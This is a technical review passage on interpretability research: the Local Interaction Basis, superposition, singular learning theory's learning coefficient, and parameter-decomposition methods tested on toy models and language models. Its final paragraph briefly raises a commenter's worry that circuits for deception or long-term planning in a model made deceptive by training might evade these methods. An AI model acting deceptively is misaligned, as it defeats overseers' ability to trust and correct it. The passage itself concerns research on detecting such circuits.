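The closest later test came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, added a second criterion, which is how each direction in a layer affects the next layer. Their method (LIB) starts at the final layer and works backwards, and it rotates each earlier layer's activations twice:

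1. The first rotation is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. The method drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest to have equal variance.
2. The second rotation uses the gradients of the next layer's features with respect to the current layer's directions, collected over the data. The method aligns the axes with the main directions of these gradients, drops directions with almost no effect, and scales the others by their importance.

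After the first step, the features stay uncorrelated and equally large however the axes are rotated, as in the example with x and x². The second step picks the rotation that should make the connections between layers as sparse as possible.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) motivated the two rotations by approximating each layer's part of the Hessian as a product of two Gram matrices, one for activations and one for sensitivities. The approximation assumes that activations and sensitivities vary independently and that the layers can be treated separately. They acknowledged that these assumptions were strong.

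Bushnaq and Heimersheim's team compared LIB with PCA alone. The comparison also helps judge the 2022 proposal, because PCA differs from the post's procedure only in first subtracting the average activation.

The team trained five small transformers, from different random starting points, on modular addition (adding two numbers and giving the remainder after division by 113). Such networks are known to solve this task with waves of a few frequencies, so a good feature should mostly contain a single frequency.

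LIB was better than PCA at leaving out directions that the network did not use. In the middle layer, the researchers counted about 14 irrelevant features in the PCA basis across the five networks, and only 3 in the LIB basis. They also counted how many of the top ten features in each of the three layers were dominated by a single frequency. LIB had more of these in only one of the five networks, with 13 to PCA's 5. The two methods tied in three networks, and PCA had slightly more in the other. LIB gave sparser connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the other layer in only three.

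The results were better for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of animals and vehicles. LIB gave sparser connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks, and 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve almost all of the accuracy. LIB also found a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several directions. In the final layer, LIB's direction separated the two nearly as well as the whole network did, scoring 0.932 against 0.946 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

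The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the variation along this direction, so the direction might have had a second function. To check, the researchers set the direction to its average value for the correct category, which raised the network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This shows that the network uses the direction roughly as they supposed, although some improvement is unsurprising because the change gives the network part of the answer. These classifiers were weak and probably relied on simple cues such as colour and brightness.

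The method did not work well on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. A word's position in the text explained about 97% of the variation along the four most important directions in a typical layer. The researchers could make little sense of most of the other directions they sampled. One direction responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but that description did not predict its weaker responses.

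PCA found very similar features, so the second rotation had not made them easier to interpret. With either method, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the connections without raising the loss by more than 0.1, but they considered even a 0.1 increase large. Apollo Research's forum post announcing the work, *The Local Interaction Basis*, called it "mostly a negative result".

### Why superposition would defeat the method

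LIB assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Apollo Research chose this assumption partly because it gave the simplest version of the theory and partly because other researchers were already pursuing the alternative, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out that idea less than three weeks after the post by McDougall and colleagues.

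A polysemantic neuron doesn't by itself imply superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a network could store features in orthogonal directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features, and the right rotation would separate the features completely. This is the case where the 2022 conjecture could have worked.

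But a space with n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal directions, so any further features must overlap with the others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. No two of them are orthogonal. An axis along the first feature reads 1 when that feature is active alone, but it also reads 0.31 for each of the two nearest features and −0.81 for each of the other two. That axis is therefore polysemantic, and so is every other axis in the plane. If the five features are active one at a time, equally often and equally strongly, the activations vary by the same amount in every direction, so PCA can't find a preferred direction.

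A network can tolerate this overlap if only a few features are active at once, because its nonlinear units can filter out much of the interference. Suppose two rarely active features share one dimension, and one pushes the activation up while the other pushes it down. A ReLU unit, which passes only positive values, recovers the first feature whenever the second is inactive, and a unit with the opposite sign recovers the second. Shi and colleagues report that this kind of readout becomes almost perfect as the features become rarer, while any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. PCA and LIB are both linear, so this limit applies to them.

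Superposition is a plausible explanation for the failure on GPT-2 small, but Bushnaq and colleagues offered it as speculation, and the experiment did not test it directly. Sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than a layer has dimensions, also seemed to them to find more understandable features. A reader suggested instead that gradients might miss the influence of saturated attention units. Someone replied under the post that this was unlikely, because measuring the gradients along a whole path of activations had given similar results.

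If superposition is common, "the number of features" means different things in the two fields. The Gram matrix of the pentagon layer has rank 2 whether the plane stores two features or five. The number of independent functions still determines how many directions of the basin are curved, but it could be much smaller than the number of concepts the network represents.

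## What does curvature miss, and what does singular learning theory measure instead?

Curvature can change even when a network's function stays the same, and it can miss constraints that appear only when several parameters move together. Singular learning theory (SLT) is Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models in which many parameter settings give the same function. It measures how quickly the low-loss region around a solution shrinks as the loss threshold falls, which in principle fixes both problems. But in a 2026 test on a language model, curvature accounted for almost everything the SLT measure detected near the trained parameters.

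The network w₂·ReLU(w₁x) illustrates the first problem. Suppose its only training example is the input 1 with the label 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) for (w₁, w₂) give the same output on every possible input, but the non-zero curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) proved that this kind of rescaling can make the sharpest curvature of any minimum with a non-zero Hessian arbitrarily large. This is a problem for measures of width but not for Hebbar's rank count.

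The rank count can fail too, as Becker-Kahn's examples showed. In their 2024 paper on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues consider the loss w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the solutions form a cross. At the origin, all the second derivatives vanish, so the Hessian has rank 0. This implies that both parameters are free, but moving both away from zero at once raises the loss.

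### The local learning coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. For small ε it behaves like

V(ε) ≈ C · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). Lau and colleagues introduced it in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) by restricting Watanabe's global coefficient to the neighbourhood of one solution. A lower λ means the region shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. The multiplicity m adds a weaker logarithmic correction.

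When the loss threshold ε falls by a factor of 100, the area of the strip of solutions around (a − 1)² shrinks by a factor of 10, and the area of the disc around (a − 1)² + b² shrinks by a factor of 100. Their LLCs are therefore ½ and 1. In general, the region's width in each curved direction is proportional to √ε, so a loss with r curved directions and no other constraints has an LLC of r/2, half the rank of the Hessian.

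For the cross, the low-loss area inside the square from −1 to 1 is 4√ε · (1 + ½ log 1/ε). The LLC at the origin is therefore ½, the value for one constrained parameter, whereas half the rank of the Hessian there is 0.

The LLC also stays the same under rescaling, because stretching a coordinate multiplies the volume by a constant without changing the exponent. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) credits Lau and colleagues with proving that the LLC is unchanged by any smooth, reversible change of coordinates near the solution.

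This robustness also makes the LLC insensitive to the differences in width that the Gram matrix of McDougall and colleagues was good at measuring. The basin of (a − 1)² + 0.01b² has ten times the area of the round bowl at any small threshold, but both have an LLC of 1. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, warns that calling a solution with a lower LLC "broader" can be misleading.

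SLT cares about the exponent because it is a theory of Bayesian learning, in which each new example updates a probability distribution over all parameter settings. If the loss L is the average negative log-probability of the data, then after n examples the region around a solution has a weight roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

Among solutions that fit equally well, Bayesian learning therefore gives the most posterior weight to the one with the lowest LLC. With 1,000 examples, a solution whose LLC is lower by 1 gets about 1,000 times the weight, ignoring constant factors. A simpler but less accurate solution can dominate at first, then quite suddenly lose out to a more accurate one as the data accumulate. Gradient descent may not behave this way.

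### Adapting the measure to trained networks

Bushnaq and colleagues saw three obstacles to using the LLC for interpretability. Different functions can have the same training loss, real networks often stop training before they reach a minimum, and the limit ε → 0 detects only exact degeneracy.

They dealt with the first two by replacing the training loss with a behavioral loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original:

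L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(θ, x) − f(θ*, x)‖²

The trained network θ* is always a minimum of this loss, and any parameter setting with zero loss gives the same outputs as θ* on all the training data. Using this loss also fixes a weakness in the 2022 derivations, because the error term in the Hessian is zero by construction. The Gram-matrix formula is therefore exact even for a network that fits its labels badly.

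For the remaining obstacle, they stopped taking the limit. The learning coefficient at a finite loss scale is

λ(ε) = d log V(ε) / d log ε

and twice this number, computed with the behavioral loss, is the effective parameter count. The idea is that a trained network consists of an algorithm plus some noise, and that ε should be about the size of the noise.

Their example is the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. (The paper gives the crossover as c^(1/4), apparently by mistake.) Well above a loss of c⁴, the quartic term dominates, so V ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and λ(ε) ≈ ¼. Well below c⁴, the quadratic term dominates, so V ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ ½. With c = 0.1, λ(ε) is 0.26 at a loss of 0.01, 0.36 at 0.0001 and 0.50 at 0.000001.

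A nearly flat direction can still count as constrained at a finite scale. In (a − 1)² + 0.01b², the coefficient stays at 1 until ε is large enough for the low-loss region to reach the edge of the neighbourhood under study. The coefficient can therefore depend on the size of the neighbourhood as well as on ε. Bushnaq and colleagues say that choosing ε is an open problem. They suggest basing it on the variation between runs when comparing training runs with different random seeds.

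### Where the free directions come from

The 2024 paper identifies three structures inside a network that create free directions. The counts below are for fully connected ReLU networks:

| Structure | Directions with zero curvature |
|---|---|
| A linear dependence among the activations in a layer | One for each unit in the next layer |
| A linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer | One for each unit in the previous layer |
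| A block of s units that are on for exactly the same inputs | Up to s² |

The 2022 idea about features corresponds to the case of dependent activations. If one unit's activation is always the sum of two others', different weights in the next layer can produce the same output. With 100 units in the next layer, each such dependence adds 100 independent directions in which the weights can move any distance without changing the loss. Moving in a direction that comes from dependent gradients may still raise the loss through higher-order terms.

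Hebbar's information loss also creates dependence, but only in some cases. Merging inputs guarantees dependent activations if it leaves fewer distinct activation patterns than the layer has units. A unit that is off for every input creates both kinds of dependence, so its outgoing weights are free to vary, as are the incoming weights that Hebbar described.

Both 2022 accounts omit synchronised units, meaning units that switch on and off together, although these are closely related to the linear regions that explain many low ranks without any lost information. Synchronised units act as a single linear layer, so one can mix their incoming weights and undo the mixing in their outgoing weights. In a layer of 100 units, this gives 100 free directions if every unit has a different pattern, which are the ordinary rescalings, and can give 10,000 if all the units are synchronised. Bushnaq and colleagues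 warn that some of these directions may already have been counted under dependent activations, so adding up the table could count them twice.

Exact dependence is unlikely in a real network, but at a finite loss scale ε, activation directions smaller than about √ε also count as missing. The Local Interaction Basis was an attempt to remove the first two kinds of degeneracy.

### Does modularity make a basin broader?

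The 2022 project on modularity started from the argument that modular networks should have many free directions. A module computes a lot internally but passes only a little information to the rest of the network, so there should be many ways to change its internal computation without changing what it passes on.

A reader objected that one can also treat a whole network as a single module, whose insides can change as long as its output stays the same. Splitting the network in two might even reduce this freedom, because the parameters would then have to preserve behaviour in two places instead of one. This is a good objection, because the original argument shows that modules have internal freedom, but not that they have more of it than a network without modules.

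Bushnaq and colleagues offered a better argument in 2024, based on whether free directions interfere with one another. In the cross, each parameter is free only while the other is zero, so the two apparent free directions count as one. In the loss w₁² with parameters w₁, w₂ and w₃, w₃ stays free however w₂ moves, so the two directions count as two. Free directions in two modules that share no variables can't interfere, so the network has all the free directions of both.

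If one module sends signals to the other, only changes that preserve those signals are sure to avoid interference. Weaker connections remove fewer freedoms. Bushnaq and colleagues estimate that a connection of weight w removes a share 1 − 2 log w / log ε of the freedoms that a connection of weight 1 would remove. At ε = 10⁻⁶, a weight of 0.03 removes about half as many as a weight of 1, and a weight of 0.001 removes none. They propose looking for modules by dividing the network so that the connections between the parts have the lowest possible total on this logarithmic measure.

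The argument still has a large gap, which they acknowledge. It holds the weights between the modules fixed, and changing those weights could create further freedoms or interfere with existing ones. Non-modular solutions may also far outnumber modular ones, and the most degenerate solution may be among them. They know of no compelling reason to expect this, but the argument shows only that separating modules protects the modules' existing freedoms, not that a modular network has more freedoms than a non-modular one that does the same job.

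### From Watanabe to developmental interpretability

By the time of the 2022 posts, Watanabe and a small group of students and collaborators had been developing SLT for about two decades. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, says he found SLT through Watanabe's book while looking for a way to apply geometry to deep learning. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel then asked him whether it could help with alignment. Murfet first said no, but changed his mind after reading more about the problem.

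By mid-2023 Murfet had sketched a research programme that Gietelink Oldenziel, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and others turned into developmental interpretability. It studies how structure forms inside a network during training, by analogy with developmental biology. Researchers hope to learn which patterns in the data become most deeply embedded in a model, and whether these include the ones that alignment training is meant to teach.

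Researchers can't compute V(ε) directly for a large network, so they estimate the LLC by sampling. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) gives the usual formula:

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained network)

The samples come from a noisy walk that stays close to the trained parameters and is biased towards low loss, with β controlling the strength of the bias. In a quadratic basin, each curved direction adds about ½ to the estimate, which is the correct amount.

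In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a network stores six features in two dimensions. A solution that represents five of them as a pentagon has an LLC of 7 and a loss of 0.069. The hexagon, which represents all six, has an LLC of 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The LLC in this case is just half the number of parameters that the solution fixes, and the hexagon's is 1.5 higher because it fixes three more. *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* reports that sudden drops in loss during ordinary training came with sudden changes in the LLC, but that training did not show all the transitions that occurred in Bayesian learning.

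Hoogland, Murfet and others later tracked the LLC of a transformer with about 3 million parameters as it trained on internet text. They used the LLC and other measurements to divide training into four or five stages, such as learning which words commonly follow each other and forming induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. Murfet told AXRP that these stages were mostly not visible in the loss curve. This is evidence that the LLC can detect changes inside a model. But Murfet also said that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent had no rigorous justification, so the stages don't confirm the theory's account of why training moves between solutions.

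The 2025 work on compressibility links the LLC to minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that takes the fewest bits to state. Specifying a parameter setting precisely enough to land in a region of volume V(ε) takes about log₂(1/V(ε)) bits. Halving the tolerated loss takes about λ more bits, so a network with a lower LLC should need less precision. This is a more careful version of the 1990s argument that flat solutions are simple, and it still holds when the parameters are rescaled.

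### Does singular learning theory add anything to talk of broad basins?

The LessWrong post *My impression of singular learning theory* argued that the theory's main insight is much simpler than its mathematics. If many parameter settings give the same function, that function is probably simple, and training is more likely to find it. One commenter agreed that this idea was old. The commenter thought the new part of the theory was that low-loss volume concentrates at singular points, such as the centre of a cross, but saw no clear reason for gradient descent to be drawn to them.

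Another commenter raised the function θ₁θ₂x, whose loss is θ₁²θ₂² when the target is always zero. The loss is zero along both axes, and SLT favours the origin over the other points on them. The author asked why this would matter, since all these points give the same function. The commenter answered that training stops before it reaches the exact minimum. If both parameters are 0.1 too high, the slope of the function is 0.01 near the origin but 0.11 near (0, 1).

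That is a fair reply, but the example is weak support for the LLC itself, because the LLC is ½ everywhere on the cross and only the logarithmic factor distinguishes the origin. A better example is the loss (w₁² − w₂³)², whose solutions form a curve with a cusp. The LLC is 5/12 at the cusp and ½ elsewhere on the curve. Even there, the cusp's volume advantage grows only as ε^(−1/12), so the loss threshold ε must fall by a factor of a trillion for the advantage to grow tenfold. Large networks could have much more severe singularities, so whether they matter is an empirical question.

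In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested this on the language model Pythia-1B. They gave it a bracket-matching task and studied its 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks) at 154 points in training. They perturbed one component at a time, measured how far the model's predictions moved, and split the LLC estimate into contributions from curvature and from higher-order terms. When the perturbations were small enough to preserve the predictions, the higher-order terms typically contributed 0.032% of the estimate, measured on a panel of 33 components.

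The standard sampling method detected more than curvature, but only because it moved each weight by several times its usual size and changed the model's predictions. This suggests that some published LLC estimates for large models describe a much wider region than the theory covers.

Ji and colleagues also found no definite number of constrained directions. When they made the measurement 100 times more sensitive, the count rose about 16-fold, with no sign of levelling off. An effective parameter count for such a model therefore depends heavily on the chosen loss scale.

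At the end of training, LLC estimates ranked the components in roughly the same order as the damage from removing them, with a rank correlation of 0.64. But the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, and the study covered only one model and one synthetic task. Perturbing one component at a time also misses any cross-shaped structure between two components. In a separate test on pairs, higher-order interaction terms weakly tracked the effects of removing both components.

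SLT clearly adds something in theory, and its estimates have been useful for following training. There is much less evidence that singularities, rather than the whole range of large and small curvatures, explain what those estimates show in language models.

### Decomposing the parameters

The LLC gives one number for the whole network, or for a chosen part of it, and doesn't identify which parameters do what. Bushnaq and several coauthors turned to this problem after the disappointing results of the Local Interaction Basis. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) wrote that research on degeneracy had directly inspired their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). A network that stores the fact that the sky is blue needs the relevant parameters only on some inputs, and those parameters should be free to change on all others.

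APD splits the network's parameters into components that add up to the original. For each input, it estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's behaviour. A further penalty keeps each component simple. There can be more components than a layer has dimensions, so APD can in principle handle superposition. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, but it took a lot of compute and often needed extensive tuning.

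Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decomposed gradients instead of parameters. They tested their method on a network that represents five features in two dimensions, similar to the pentagon example where PCA fails. The method found five directions in parameter space, one for each feature, although interference between the features left a reconstruction error of 19%.

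*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made APD more practical by using simpler components, rank-one matrices, and learning to predict which ones are needed for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then extended this to a small language model with 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, started with 38,912 components and ended up using about 10,000, of which an average of 205 were active at each position in the text.

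VPD directly addresses the problem of interfering freedoms. Two components may each seem unnecessary when removed alone, or the effects of removing them may cancel out when both are removed, but they may still matter in some other combination. During training, an adversary therefore searches for the most damaging way to fully or partly remove supposedly unimportant components.

The results are promising but mixed. Keeping only the important components raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original reached after about 12% of its training compute. The decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of adversarial search, diverging from the original predictions by 0.83, but after 160 steps the divergence was 25. The researchers argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but a failure this large suggests that many of the "unused" components cannot be changed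 freely without affecting the predictions.

The team nevertheless called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale" in the forum post announcing VPD, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. A commenter worried that the method relies on each component mattering for only a few words. The circuits behind deception or long-term planning, which alignment researchers most want to find, might be active much more often, especially in a model that later training had made deceptive.
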